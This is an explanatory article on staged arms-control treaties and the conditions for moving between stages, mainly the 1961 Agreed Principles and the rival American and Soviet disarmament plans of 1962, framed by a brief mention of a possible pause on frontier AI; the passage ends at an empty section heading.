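# Arms-control treaties that advance in stages only when all required states have joined, and their use for a pause on frontier AI

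## What it means for a treaty to advance in stages

Some arms-control treaties and draft treaties are divided into stages. Each stage lists weapons to destroy or activities to stop, and the parties move to the next stage only after meeting certain conditions. In a few cases, one condition is that other states have joined. The United States proposed the clearest scheme of this kind in a 1962 outline for disarming every country, and governments have since written related conditions into treaties on nuclear-free zones, nuclear testing and chemical weapons. Such a condition could also be used in a pause on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A pause is an agreed, temporary halt to the development of more capable systems.

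### The problem that stages answer

A state that gives up weapons before its rivals do runs two risks. Rivals that signed the treaty may cheat, and others may never sign and openly keep their arsenals. Inspectors can catch cheating, but they have no right to enter a country that hasn't joined. No government will disarm if each waits for the others to go first.

Dividing disarmament into stages reduces the risk to each state. Each state gives up part of what it has, checks that the others have done the same, and only then gives up more. American negotiators had this risk in mind when they opened disarmament talks with the Soviet Union in June 1961. Their first draft of principles, in the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, required that the progress of disarmament never harm security.

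A stage is a period of a treaty with its own obligations and usually its own time limit. A transition is the move from one stage to the next.

### Three conditions for moving on

Suppose three countries, Arden, Brona and Calva, have 100 missiles each. Arden and Brona conclude a treaty with three stages. Each party cuts its missiles to 60 in stage one, which lasts three years, then to 20 in stage two and to zero in stage three. At the end of the third year, Calva has not joined, and Arden's government has to judge whether it is safe to go on to stage two.

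A treaty has a completion condition if stage two cannot begin until the parties have done everything they promised for stage one and inspectors have verified it. If Brona, one of the parties, was due to scrap 40 missiles in stage one and has scrapped only 30, stage one is unfinished, even if its deadline has passed.

Brona might then scrap the last ten missiles before the inspectorate is ready for stage two. In stage one, inspectors only had to watch missiles being cut up at a depot. In stage two, they must also visit factories to make sure that nobody is building replacements, and the inspectorate has not yet hired or trained anyone for that. If stage two began then, Arden would be making much deeper cuts while knowing much less about what Brona was doing. A readiness condition keeps stage two from starting until preparations such as hiring and training inspectors are complete.

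Suppose, finally, that the inspectors are also ready, but Calva has not joined and still has its 100 missiles. If the treaty moves to the next stage, Arden and Brona will have 40 missiles between them, and by the end of stage three Calva will be the only state that still has any. An accession condition guards against this by requiring certain states, or all states, to become parties before the treaty takes effect or moves to the next stage.

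Who has to fix the problem depends on which of these conditions has failed. The parties can fix a failure of completion themselves by finishing the work, and more money and staff will usually fix a failure of readiness. Fixing a failure of accession depends on a government that has no obligation to the parties. A state whose refusal to join stops the others from advancing is a holdout, and it need not be hostile. Calva's president may have signed with enthusiasm and then lost the vote in parliament, but Arden and Brona still can't advance.

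### Joining, and the moment a treaty starts to bind

For these conditions, "accession" means becoming a party to a treaty by any legal route, including signature followed by ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. Lawyers often use the word more narrowly, for a state that joins a treaty it did not sign. A treaty enters into force when it becomes legally binding on its parties.

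These steps can be years apart. Delegates signed the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) at The Hague on 18 October 1907. The United States Senate consented to it in March 1908, the President ratified it in February 1909, and the first group of states deposited their ratifications on 27 November 1909. Under Article 7, the convention entered into force for that group sixty days later, on 26 January 1910. States that had not signed could still join by writing to the Dutch government, and the convention entered into force for each latecomer after its own sixty-day wait.

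Drafters can attach an accession condition to entry into force or to a later stage. If Calva must join before the treaty enters into force, there are no cuts, inspections or legal duties for anyone until it does. If Calva must join only before stage two begins, stage one is already running while the other states wait. If Calva never joins, the missile counts are as follows.

| Calva must join before... | Arden | Brona | Calva |
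|---|---|---|---|
| entry into force | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| stage two | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| (no accession condition) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the condition applies to entry into force, Arden and Brona are never at a disadvantage, but they don't learn whether inspection works or whether they can trust each other. If it applies only to stage two, they gain that experience and make a real reduction, but each has 40 fewer missiles than Calva for as long as Calva stays out. Calva may want to keep this advantage, which it gained by doing nothing and would lose by joining. A cautious drafter will therefore keep the first-stage cuts small enough for the parties to tolerate even if the holdout never joins.

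A good treaty also covers what happens if the time limit runs out while a condition is still unmet. The parties may agree on an extension, which prolongs the stage or moves its deadline. They may also have the right to a waiver, a declaration by a state that it will be bound even though not all the required states have joined. Arden and Brona could use waivers to go down to 20 missiles, knowing that a required state was still missing. If nobody makes a decision, the default applies, which is whatever happens under the treaty in that case. Stage one might continue with the limit of 60 still binding, stage two might begin automatically, or all obligations might lapse, leaving both countries free to rebuild. Negotiators can easily focus on the conditions and neglect the default, even though it takes effect whenever the council is deadlocked.

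In disarmament, each transition normally tightens the limits. An agreement can also start with strict limits and loosen them once a relaxation condition is met. A temporary halt, such as a pause on frontier AI, would need an arrangement like this if it is to end by agreement. Delay would then keep the strict limits in place, rather than postpone them as it does in disarmament.

### The general participation clause

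Governments made their obligations depend on other states' membership long before they drafted disarmament treaties in stages. At the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, they agreed on rules for war on land, covering such matters as prisoners and occupied territory, and added a general participation clause. Under Article 2 of the 1899 *Convention with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War on Land*, the rules ceased to bind as soon as a state outside the convention entered the war on either side. The 1907 version applied between parties "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, already had a clause of this type, as the extract in the casebook *Conduct of Hostilities* shows. The reasoning was that no army should fight under restraints that one of its enemies had never accepted. But this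 meant that a single absent belligerent, however minor, could stop all the rules from applying. In the First World War, as the legal scholar Jiří Toman points out, Montenegro was not a party to the Geneva Convention, so in strict law the convention could not apply to the conflict at all. Defendants at Nuremberg later tried the same argument on the Hague rules, since several belligerents of the Second World War had never joined. The judges found it unnecessary to decide the point, because by 1939 the rules had become binding as custom. In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, governments reversed the principle, so that parties stay bound towards one another even when a non-party is fighting; the index to the Red Cross's *Commentary on the First Geneva Convention* lists this under the abolition of the *si omnes* ("if all") clause. Unlike an accession condition in a staged treaty, the old clause switched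 off duties that already bound the parties, sometimes in the middle of a war, but any demand for complete membership will share its weakness of letting one absent state keep the rules from applying.

### The Agreed Principles of 1961

The Soviet and American disarmament plans of 1962 both started from a short text that the two countries had agreed on the year before, the Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, and Adlai Stevenson, the American representative, sent it to the General Assembly on 20 September 1961 (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961, *Letter dated 20 September 1961 from the Permanent Representatives*). John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, had led the American side in the talks, which ran through the summer in Washington, Moscow and New York, and historians usually call the result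 the McCloy-Zorin statement.

The two governments declared a goal of "general and complete disarmament", which the General Assembly had unanimously endorsed in 1959. Under their statement, every nation would disband its armed forces, dismantle its bases, close its military training schools and end military spending. It would also eliminate its nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons and the means of delivering them. States would keep only the non-nuclear arms and forces they needed for internal order and the personal security of citizens, and would supply men for a United Nations peace force. Because disarmament on this scale also required reliable ways to settle disputes, the two governments called for stronger institutions for keeping the peace as weapons were destroyed.

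Under the fourth principle, states were to carry out the programme in an agreed sequence, with a time limit for each measure and each stage. Moving to the next stage required meeting both a completion condition and a readiness condition. After a review of the stage just ended, there had to be "a decision that all such measures have been implemented and verified". The same decision had to confirm that any additional verification arrangements required for the next stage were, "when appropriate", ready to operate.

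The wording on time limits left a disagreement unstated. Six days earlier, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), Zorin had pressed for a fixed date for completing disarmament, and argued that without it nobody could verify that states were carrying out the treaty. McCloy thought it more realistic to examine progress at each stage. The agreed text sets time limits for stages and measures but no final date, which is much closer to McCloy's position. This difference matters for any treaty with conditions on its transitions, because under a fixed final date, every extension of an early stage leaves less time for the later ones, and pressure builds to move on whether or not the conditions are met.

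The fifth principle required disarmament to be balanced, so that no state or group of states would gain a military advantage at any stage and security would be equal for all. This was a more general form of the American worry of June. The principle was very hard to apply because countries held different mixtures of weapons, and a cut that looked even on paper could favour whichever side relied less on the weapon being cut.

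Verification gave the negotiators the most trouble. Zorin accepted strict control over each step of disarmament, but he held that any further control would amount to gathering intelligence. The sixth principle moved far towards the American view. It called for an International Disarmament Organization, with all parties as members, whose inspectors would have unrestricted access "without veto to all places" as far as effective verification required. But it omitted a sentence that would have extended verification to the forces and weapons that states kept at each stage, as well as those they destroyed. McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, reported that the Soviets accepted everything else in the American text. They recommended dropping the sentence, reserving the question for later, and stating the American position on clandestine activities in a separate letter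 to Zorin.

That omission makes the completion condition ambiguous. In the invented example, an inspector who may only watch Brona scrap 40 missiles can confirm that 40 are gone but not that 60 remain, since Brona may have started with 130. Moscow and Washington could therefore have interpreted "implemented and verified" differently and disagreed in good faith about whether a first stage was over.

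McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean wanted the press to understand the result as a fairly limited step that cleared away an obstacle to talks. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said in a telephone call that it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note on McCloy and Dean's telegram. The two governments had not yet settled which states should take part in the negotiations. A draft General Assembly resolution in the State Department's *Telegram 913 to USUN, October 13*, welcomed the principles, recommended them as the basis for negotiation and noted that there was still no agreement on the forum.

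The statement also did not specify who would decide whether to move from one stage to the next. It might have been a vote of all the parties, a small council, or an agreement between Moscow and Washington. The International Disarmament Organization would have run inspection and control, but the text gave it no power over transitions. The words "without veto" applied to inspectors' access, not to transitions. In the September talks, Zorin had wanted a "troika" of three groups of states to run the international armed forces, and McCloy had objected that this would allow a veto. A veto over transitions would have raised the same dispute, and the text did not say what would happen in a deadlock.

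The principles were just as open about which states must have joined. They called for general disarmament covering "every nation" but did not require any particular state, or any number of states, to be a party before the first stage or a later one began. The balance principle gives a reason for such a requirement, because a strong military power outside the treaty would gain the advantage that the principle ruled out. The two governments did not jointly draw that conclusion, and they wrote separate plans the next spring. The Soviet draft, reprinted in the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977), gave the decision on transitions to the International Disarmament Organization, while the American outline made the membership of other states a condition of moving to the next stage.

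## The United States outline of 1962 and its conditions for moving on

In December 1961, three months after the Agreed Principles, the General Assembly endorsed the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the forum Moscow and Washington had finally agreed on for the talks. The committee met in Geneva from March 1962. *Peace-Keeping and Disarmament* (Neidle, 1963) lists seventeen countries that took part; France, the eighteenth, stayed away. The United States submitted its plan there on 18 April and amended it in August. In November, Stevenson sent the April text and two August amendments to the United Nations for circulation to all members (Stevenson, 1962, *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*).

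The plan was an outline of a treaty, and the foreword to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) states that it was "not a draft treaty". Its drafters wrote in the conditional and left many numbers and lists blank for negotiators to fill in.

### The three stages

Stage I begins when the treaty enters into force and lasts three years. A group of "specified Parties", which the negotiators had yet to name, cuts its major weapons by 30 percent, including heavy bombers, long-range missiles, tanks, artillery and warships. The United States and the Soviet Union each reduce their armed forces to 2.1 million. All parties stop nuclear tests and stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, but keep their existing warheads and only study how to eliminate them later.

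Stage II also lasts three years. The same states halve their remaining major weapons, and American and Soviet forces fall to 1.05 million each. Cuts begin in small arms, light aircraft and other lesser equipment. The parties halve their stocks of chemical and biological weapons, reduce their nuclear material for weapons to an agreed minimum and set up a United Nations Peace Force. Stage III has no fixed length. States eliminate all arms except the non-nuclear ones they need for internal order, "as promptly as possible" within an agreed period, while the peace force grows until no state can challenge it.

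### Completion and readiness

Both transitions depend on the same three conditions: completion, readiness and accession. For weapons, completion had to account for new production, because factories would still be running in Stage I. The April text therefore required a state to destroy one additional weapon for each new one it built. If a state with 1,000 tanks had to scrap 300 and built 50 new ones, it would have to scrap 350 in total and would end the stage with 700. Without this rule, it would end with 750.

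For larger aircraft and longer-range missiles, the April text added a second measure, called destructive capability, which also had to fall by 30 percent. This was meant to stop states from replacing old weapons with fewer, deadlier ones, but negotiators would first have had to agree on how to measure destructive capability. On 6 August, Arthur Dean, who now led the United States delegation in Geneva, proposed dropping the measure, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting* (1962). Under his amendment, a state could build a weapon only to replace another of exactly the same type. A new B-52 bomber could replace a B-52 that had crashed, but a Minuteman missile could not. States could not produce new types at all. Inspectors could then check the 30 percent cut by counting weapons.

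The outline's readiness condition was broader than the one in the Agreed Principles, which covered only verification arrangements. The American drafters dropped the word "verification" when they restated this principle, and their transition clause required "all preparations" for the next stage.

Some of those preparations were international agreements. During Stage I, the parties had to settle the composition, command and financing of the peace force, and agree on what to do about nuclear, chemical and biological stockpiles. During Stage II, they had to adopt any rules of international conduct needed for Stage III to begin. Extra money and staff would not help much with these. Two governments that had scrapped their missiles on schedule might still have been unable to begin Stage II because they disagreed about who should command the peace force.

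### Which states had to join

The outline requires more states to join before each new stage of disarmament. The United States, the Soviet Union and other agreed states must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. Stage II cannot begin until "all militarily significant states" are parties, and Stage III cannot begin until every state with armed forces and armaments is a party.

Requiring more states to join before each later stage makes military sense. A country outside the treaty with 200 tanks is no danger to one that still has 7,000, but it could overrun a neighbour that has none. Stage I could start with few members because the largest powers would still have 70 percent of their major weapons at the end of it, but the last stage could not.

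The outline does not define "militarily significant". The term might refer to the size of a state's army, its possession of nuclear weapons or its position next to a rival. The outline provides for a list of "specified Parties" that would make the Stage I cuts, but does not connect it to the accession condition. The general provisions at the end add to the uncertainty by requiring the treaty to specify that the accession of "certain militarily significant States" is essential for particular stages, or for the treaty's "continued effectiveness". "Certain" suggests a list of names, whereas the transition clause says "all". If the negotiators never wrote such a list, the parties would have to decide at the end of Stage I whether a missing state was militarily significant, when each government would already know which answer suited it.

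The test for Stage III is much clearer, since it is usually obvious whether a state has an army. But like the old general participation clause, it lets a small state with a few battalions stop the process just as a great power could.

The parties promised to make every effort to persuade other "states or authorities" to join, but the outline set no penalty for staying out and offered no reward for joining. Members of the United Nations or its specialized agencies could join freely, but any other state needed the approval of the General Conference, in which all parties sat, on the recommendation of a smaller Control Council. Stage II might therefore have required the participation of a state, such as Communist China, that needed permission to join.

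### Inspection by zones

The International Disarmament Organization, the inspectorate called for in the Agreed Principles, was to gather the evidence that a stage was complete. Destruction was the easiest part to verify. Stage I had three one-year steps. In each, a state would move a third of the weapons it had to give up into depots supervised by the organization, then destroy them or convert them to peaceful uses. Inspectors would also visit declared factories and test sites. Counting weapons in depots did not solve the problem of undeclared weapons, which the negotiators of 1961 had put aside.

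The United States outline offers inspection by zones as an example of a workable arrangement. Each party divides its territory into an agreed number of zones. At the start of each step, it declares the total weapons and forces in each zone but not their exact locations. Parties other than the inspected state and its associates then choose which zones to search. Once a zone is chosen, the state discloses the exact locations of the weapons and forces there, and inspectors search from the air and on the ground, with precautions against anyone moving weapons in or out. The zone stays open to inspection while the search extends to others. By the end of Stage III, inspectors will have covered the whole country.

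Under this arrangement, a government would reveal the location of its forces one zone at a time, which partly addressed Zorin's complaint that control beyond the weapons being destroyed was espionage.

The extent of inspection was to depend on how much disarmament was under way and how dangerous a violation would be, but the outline gives no formula. Suppose a country is divided into ten zones and inspectors search three of them during Stage I, roughly in line with the 30 percent cut. If the government hides all its undeclared missiles in one zone and the other parties choose zones at random, they have a 30 percent chance of picking it. If it spreads the missiles over four zones, the chance of searching at least one of them rises to 83 percent. Intelligence from satellites or defectors would improve these odds, but a small stock in a single place could still easily go undetected through Stage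 I.

That risk was tolerable early on, when each major power would still have hundreds of missiles and a few hidden ones would matter little. They would matter a great deal once everyone else had none, so the search had to be complete by the end. But in this example, inspectors would still not have searched seven of the ten zones at the first transition, and a government that wanted to object in good faith would usually have had grounds to do so.

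### From month 33 to month 39

The Control Council, the disarmament organization's executive body, would have all "the major signatory Powers" as permanent members, with other parties serving in rotation. The outline does not name those powers or fix the council's size.

If the treaty enters into force on 1 January 1965, Stage I ends on 31 December 1967. The parties disarm in yearly steps, but no vote takes place at the end of the first or second year. The Control Council begins its review on 1 October, when three months of the stage remain, and examines whether all the conditions for Stage II will exist when Stage I ends.

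If any permanent member of the Control Council then declares that a condition is unmet, it gets an extension on request. The outline requires neither a supporting vote nor proof that the condition is unmet. The extension can be split into several periods but cannot exceed three months in total, so Stage I ends on 31 March 1968 at the latest. A second decision follows, and the April and August versions differ on who makes it.

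The three-month limit suits cases where a state has not finished the work a stage requires. If Brona, in the earlier example, still has ten missiles to scrap, it can scrap them by March. The limit is much less suitable when a required state has not joined. The United States wanted to join the Hague convention of 1907, but took more than a year to ratify it. A three-month extension will help only if the missing state is already close to ratifying.

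The same timetable applies at the end of Stage II. If the parties used both extensions in full and both second decisions were favourable, Stage III would begin six and a half years after entry into force.

### The Security Council or a two-thirds vote

Under the April text, if a permanent member of the Control Council still objects after the extension, the question goes to a special session of the UN Security Council. Stage II begins only if the Security Council determines that the conditions exist. The outline sets no special voting rule, so the normal one would presumably have applied. In 1962, a substantive decision needed the votes of seven of the Security Council's eleven members, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto it.

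This gave states that might never have joined the treaty the power to block its progress. France took no part in the Geneva talks, but as a permanent member of the Security Council it could have kept the United States and the Soviet Union from moving to deeper cuts. The government on Taiwan, which then held China's seat, could have done the same.

The amendment of 8 August kept the conditions and the extension but removed the Security Council from the procedure, as Neidle also notes. Transition would instead require a vote of two-thirds of the Control Council, "including at least the United States and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics". If the matter remained unresolved after an extension, the Council would vote again under the same rule.

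| Who objects after the extension | April version | Version of 8 August |
|---|---|---|
| United States or Soviet Union | Can block, by veto in the Security Council | Can block, by withholding its vote in the Control Council |
| Britain, France or China | Can block, by veto in the Security Council | Cannot block alone |
| Another permanent member of the Control Council | Can send the question to the Security Council | Cannot block alone |
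| More than a third of the Control Council | No stated power to block | Can block |
| Five of the eleven members of the Security Council | Can block | No role |

Washington and Moscow could therefore block the transition in either version. The amendment took away every other state's power to block it alone, and left the other permanent members of the Control Council only the right to delay it by three months. It also made an uncontested transition harder. The April text called for a "determination" that the conditions existed, but gave the Control Council no voting rule for making one when no state objected. After the amendment, Washington and Moscow both had to vote in favour every time, so an abstention by either would stop the transition.

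The new procedure left some cases unclear. Britain, a permanent member of the Control Council, might have declared a condition unmet while two-thirds of the members, including both superpowers, voted to go ahead. On the most natural reading, Britain would get its extension and the Control Council would vote again in March. The reverse case is harder. If a group of rotating members defeated the motion while every permanent member supported it, nobody entitled to an extension would have objected, and Stage I would run out.

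The amendment also required members of the Control Council to judge the conditions "in the light of specified criteria". Such criteria could have settled in advance how many zones inspectors must search, or which states were militarily significant, but the amendment left the criteria for later negotiation. Even detailed criteria would not have obliged a government to vote yes. Under the April text, a party could take an unsettled dispute about the treaty's meaning to the International Court of Justice, and the court might well have ruled that a condition had been met. But Stage II would still have needed the votes of the United States and the Soviet Union, because nothing in the outline allowed a ruling to replace them.

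In both versions, Stage II begins only if the parties decide to begin it, so a deadlock leaves them in Stage I. This is safer for a state worried about being cheated, because a rival cannot push it into deeper cuts by stalling.

Neither version covers what happens after a second failure. The outline provides for no extension beyond the three months and sets no date for another vote. More seriously, it is unclear whether the limits of Stage I would still bind anyone. The outline provides for earlier obligations to continue during Stage II, during Stage III and after the end of Stage III, but has no similar provision for a Stage I that expires without a successor. One can argue that the limits continue, since the whole aim was a "permanent state" of disarmament and the ban on nuclear tests, for example, has no end date. One can also argue that they lapse, since the outline gives Stage I an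 agreed period, caps its extension and allows that the accession of certain states may be essential to the treaty's "continued effectiveness". A finished treaty would have had to settle whether a holdout keeps the parties at 70 percent of their old arsenals or frees them to rearm.

### Joining late

The outline provides for states that start disarming later than others. In Stage II, a party that cut its major weapons by 30 percent in Stage I cuts the remainder by 50 percent, while a party that made no such cuts reduces by 65 percent. The rule covers newcomers and any early members left off the list of specified parties.

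If two states each start with 1,000 tanks, the early joiner cuts to 700 in Stage I and halves that to 350 in Stage II. The late joiner scraps 650 in Stage II alone and also ends with 350. Stage II cuts proceed in yearly steps, as in Stage I, so the late joiner does not have to destroy everything at once. The holdings below assume that both states keep to schedule and there is no extension.

| End of year | Joins at the start | Joins for Stage II | Late joiner's lead |
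|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 700 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 583 | 783 | 200 |
| 5 | 467 | 567 | 100 |
| 6 | 350 | 350 | 0 |

The late joiner ends with no more arms than the early joiner, but it is stronger for almost six years. Until it joins, it admits no inspectors and remains free to test nuclear weapons and produce material for them. But it must then disarm faster, destroying about 217 tanks a year, while the early joiner never destroys more than 117. It also has no vote in the Control Council during Stage I, when the parties work out how to deal with nuclear stockpiles.

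The final count is equal only if the late joiner's arsenal has not grown before it joins. Early joiners calculate their 30 percent cut from their inventory on an agreed date, while late joiners calculate their 65 percent cut from what they have when Stage II begins. A late joiner that builds another 200 tanks during the three years starts from 1,200 and ends with 420, 70 more than the early joiner. The treaty would have to require a cut of about 71 percent to bring it down to 350. Inspectors would find it hard to tell how much of the arsenal was new, because they had no access to the country during the buildup.

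The outline's rule for soldiers gives a state no reason to build up its forces before joining. A state that made no cuts in Stage I must reduce its forces to an agreed level consistent with everyone else's, and in no case above the American and Soviet level of 1.05 million. Any extra troops it recruited beforehand would have to be cut to meet the same ceiling. A ceiling on tanks, or a percentage cut measured from one common date for all states, would have removed most of the incentive to build more before joining.

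How long a state can profit from waiting depends on its military importance. A militarily significant state can stay out for at most 39 months before its absence stops the others, and its bargaining power is greatest just before that deadline. A smaller state can wait until Stage III. The outline sets no special rule for joining that late, because by then all parties are reducing their forces to the same low level. A smaller state could still have its full 1,000 tanks at the end of year six, when the states that joined at the start are down to 350.

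## The Soviet draft of 1962 and why neither plan was adopted

The Soviet Union submitted its own plan in Geneva on 15 March 1962, nearly five weeks before the American outline. It was a full treaty of 48 articles, and it treated states that had not joined differently from the American plan. Most of the important military powers had to join before disarmament began, and no further state had to join after that. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962) contains the March text, and *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986) gives the changes Moscow made to it up to 1965.

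### Missiles and foreign bases first

The first stage of the Soviet draft lasts 15 months. In that time, the parties destroy every means of delivering nuclear weapons: missiles of all ranges, all submarines, and any aircraft, surface warship or gun that could deliver one. They also close their foreign bases and bring their troops home. American and Soviet forces fall to 1.7 million each, including civilian employees.

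The parties keep their warheads until the second stage, which also lasts 15 months. In that stage they destroy all nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union cut their forces to 1 million each. In the third stage, which takes a year, states disband their remaining forces, abolish their war ministries and general staffs, and keep only police with light firearms.

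The Soviet government had earlier proposed a different order. In a declaration of September 1959, which Potyarkin and Kortunov also reprint, it proposed cutting troops first and destroying missiles and nuclear weapons last.

The draft gives the parties four years, with six months to set up the inspectorate and 42 months for the three stages. The September 1962 revision lengthened the first stage to 18 months and the second to 24, which raised the total to five years, including the same six months of preparation. Neither timetable had any slack, so if the first stage had overrun by three months, the parties would have had to rush a later stage or miss the treaty's deadline.

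### The two transition rules compared

Article 1 of the Soviet draft follows the Agreed Principles of 1961 almost word for word. The International Disarmament Organization must decide that the parties have "carried out and verified" the measures of one stage and are ready to verify those of the next. Under Article 20, the organization uses the last three months of the first stage to "review the results" and report on them, and Article 29 repeats the procedure for the second stage.

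The draft does not specify which body of the organization makes the decision. It could be the Conference, where every party has a seat, or the smaller Control Council, which consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and an unspecified number of elected states. In both bodies, each state has one vote, and all non-procedural decisions require a two-thirds majority.

| | American outline (August 1962) | Soviet draft |
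|---|---|---|
| Vote needed to move on | Two-thirds of the Control Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union | Two-thirds, with no state's consent essential |
| Preparations that must be ready | All preparations for the next stage | Verification measures only |
| Extension | Up to three months, at the request of a permanent member of the Control Council | None |
| States needed for entry into force | The United States, the Soviet Union and other agreed states | All permanent members of the UN Security Council, their military allies and a number of non-aligned states |
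| States needed for later stages | All militarily significant states, then all states with armed forces | No further states |
| Default if the vote fails | No transition; unclear whether Stage I limits continue | No transition; no rule for what follows |

On a strict reading, the accession condition in Article 46 required around fifty states to ratify before anyone scrapped a missile, because the United States had allies in Western Europe, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. Albania could have blocked the treaty alone, because it still formally belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact despite having broken with Moscow in 1961.

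The condition also missed states that mattered a great deal to their neighbours. Pakistan, as an American ally, had to ratify before the treaty could enter into force. India was non-aligned, so the treaty could have entered into force without it if enough other non-aligned states had joined. Pakistan would then have had to disband its army within four years whether or not India had agreed to do the same. The American rule would have delayed Stage II until India joined, if the parties counted India as militarily significant.

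### The veto

The Soviet Union's acceptance of majority voting on transitions is surprising, because it had long defended its veto in the Security Council. The Soviet government explained its position in a memorandum that accompanied the draft and is also in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's communication. The disarmament organization would only "establish facts", such as whether states had completed the measures of a stage, and the Soviet government saw no need for a veto over facts. Punishing violators would remain with the Security Council, where Moscow kept its veto. The Soviet government also insisted that any international force act only by agreement among three groups of states: the socialist countries, the members of Western alliances and the neutrals.

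Suppose the Control Council had 15 members, five from each of these groups. Ten votes would carry a transition, so neither the five Western members nor the five socialist members could block it on their own. Either bloc would need to win over at least one neutral state.

American policy had moved in the opposite direction. The United States programme of September 1961 let the disarmament organization "determine the transition from one stage to the next". By August 1962, Washington wanted each transition to require both American and Soviet consent. There is a good case for this, because a vote to move on also commits each state to give up more weapons. Under majority rule, if ten governments were satisfied that the first stage was complete but American intelligence had found signs of hidden missiles, the United States would have to disarm further based on other governments' judgement.

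### Inspecting the arms a state kept

How much a majority vote could safely decide depended on what the inspectors had been allowed to see. The Soviet memorandum limited them to the weapons and installations states were giving up at each stage. They could watch the destruction of missiles, visit airfields and ports, and monitor the factories that had made the weapons, but they could not count the arms a state was still entitled to keep. They would have access "at any time to any point" in a country only after complete disarmament.

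The Soviet Union gave three reasons for opposing inspection of retained forces. First, it would harm national security while states still had forces to protect. Second, it was unnecessary, because neither side knew the other's exact strength in 1962 anyway, and agreed reductions would make war less likely even if that uncertainty remained. Third, the uninspected forces would shrink at every stage until none remained.

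The American programme required inspectors to verify that retained forces and arms "do not exceed agreed levels at any stage", a point that the Agreed Principles had left open. Undeclared weapons were a much greater danger under the Soviet timetable than under the American one. If a country secretly kept 20 long-range missiles, its rivals would have none at the end of the Soviet first stage, but the warheads for the hidden missiles would still be legal. Inspectors would not yet have the right to search the whole country, and a two-thirds vote could still move every country into the second stage.

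### The order of cuts

The Soviet government argued that without missiles, bombers and submarines no state could launch a nuclear attack, even if it still had warheads. It claimed to be making a sacrifice, because its rockets were the most advanced in the world. In return it expected the closure of foreign bases and the withdrawal of troops, which the memorandum described as "indissolubly interconnected" with the destruction of missiles.

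The bargain was less even than the memorandum suggested. By 1962 the United States had more long-range missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union and relied far more on overseas bases. American troops in West Germany would have had to withdraw across the Atlantic, and Soviet troops in East Germany a few hundred miles overland. The American plan avoided this unevenness by cutting every major type of weapon by the same percentage, which would have roughly preserved the balance between the two sides.

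The Soviet Union also objected to equal percentages. On 1 August its delegate argued that states would meet the 30 percent cut by scrapping worn-out weapons while their factories made better ones, so that "under the guise of disarmament, a renewal of armaments would take place". The objection was fair, since the April outline did allow limited production in Stage I. According to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Dean quoted the charge five days later when he presented the American amendment banning new types of weapons. He also proposed to forbid any expansion of arms factories and to set an annual quota for missile test flights.

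The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament made little progress on a common text. It held 46 plenary meetings between 14 March and 1 June 1962, by which time it had provisionally accepted a draft preamble that still contained alternative wordings. The title was also unsettled, with the American phrase "in a Peaceful World" in brackets. In one debate, the Romanian delegate, Macovescu, accused the United States of opposing work on an actual treaty. He argued that it was still defending an outline when the general outlines had been agreed the year before.

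### France and China

Two states that any serious accession condition had to cover took no part in these debates. One was France, whose seat President de Gaulle left empty because he expected nothing from such a large body and wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate among themselves. France had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and was building a nuclear force, which either plan would have eliminated. Under the Soviet draft, the treaty could not have entered into force unless France ratified it.

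The People's Republic of China had no seat at the disarmament talks. It governed the mainland and had an army of more than two million, but the rival government on Taiwan represented China at the United Nations. The United States recognised the government on Taiwan, while the Soviet Union recognised the People's Republic. In January 1960, the People's Republic had announced that it would not be bound by any disarmament agreement unless it had formally taken part and signed.

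Requiring China to join therefore raised the question of which government could sign for it. Taipei's signature would have satisfied American lawyers but would not have disarmed any soldiers on the mainland. If Beijing had signed as the government of China, the United States would have come close to recognising it, and Taipei would have protested. The Soviet declaration of 1959 had named the People's Republic and given it the same ceiling of 1.7 million troops as the two superpowers. The 1962 draft left the figures blank for every country except the two superpowers.

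The problem remained under Article 46, which required ratification by China, as a permanent member of the Security Council, and by the permanent members' allies. The article did not specify which China. Beijing had been allied with Moscow since 1950, and Taipei had a defence treaty with Washington. Whichever government counted as the permanent member, the other would have had to ratify as an ally, and each would have had to accept the other as a state. The two Germanies and the two Koreas, all allied with one side or the other, presented the same difficulty.

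The American drafters probably had such cases in mind when they promised to persuade other "states or authorities" to join. The word "authorities" allowed Washington to press Beijing to accept the treaty without conceding that the regime there was the government of a state. But the conditions for moving to Stages II and III mentioned only states. A lawyer could therefore argue that a regime outside the treaty did not block a transition if the parties had never recognised it as a state. This argument would have let the treaty advance while one of the world's largest armies remained outside it, which the conditions were meant to prevent.

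Practical cooperation was easier. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, described how weather stations around the world exchanged data that could help detect nuclear tests. Beijing could not join the World Meteorological Organization because Taipei already represented China there. Instead, it shared its readings with Japan under a bilateral arrangement, and Japan passed them on to everyone else.

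### Were the plans written to be refused?

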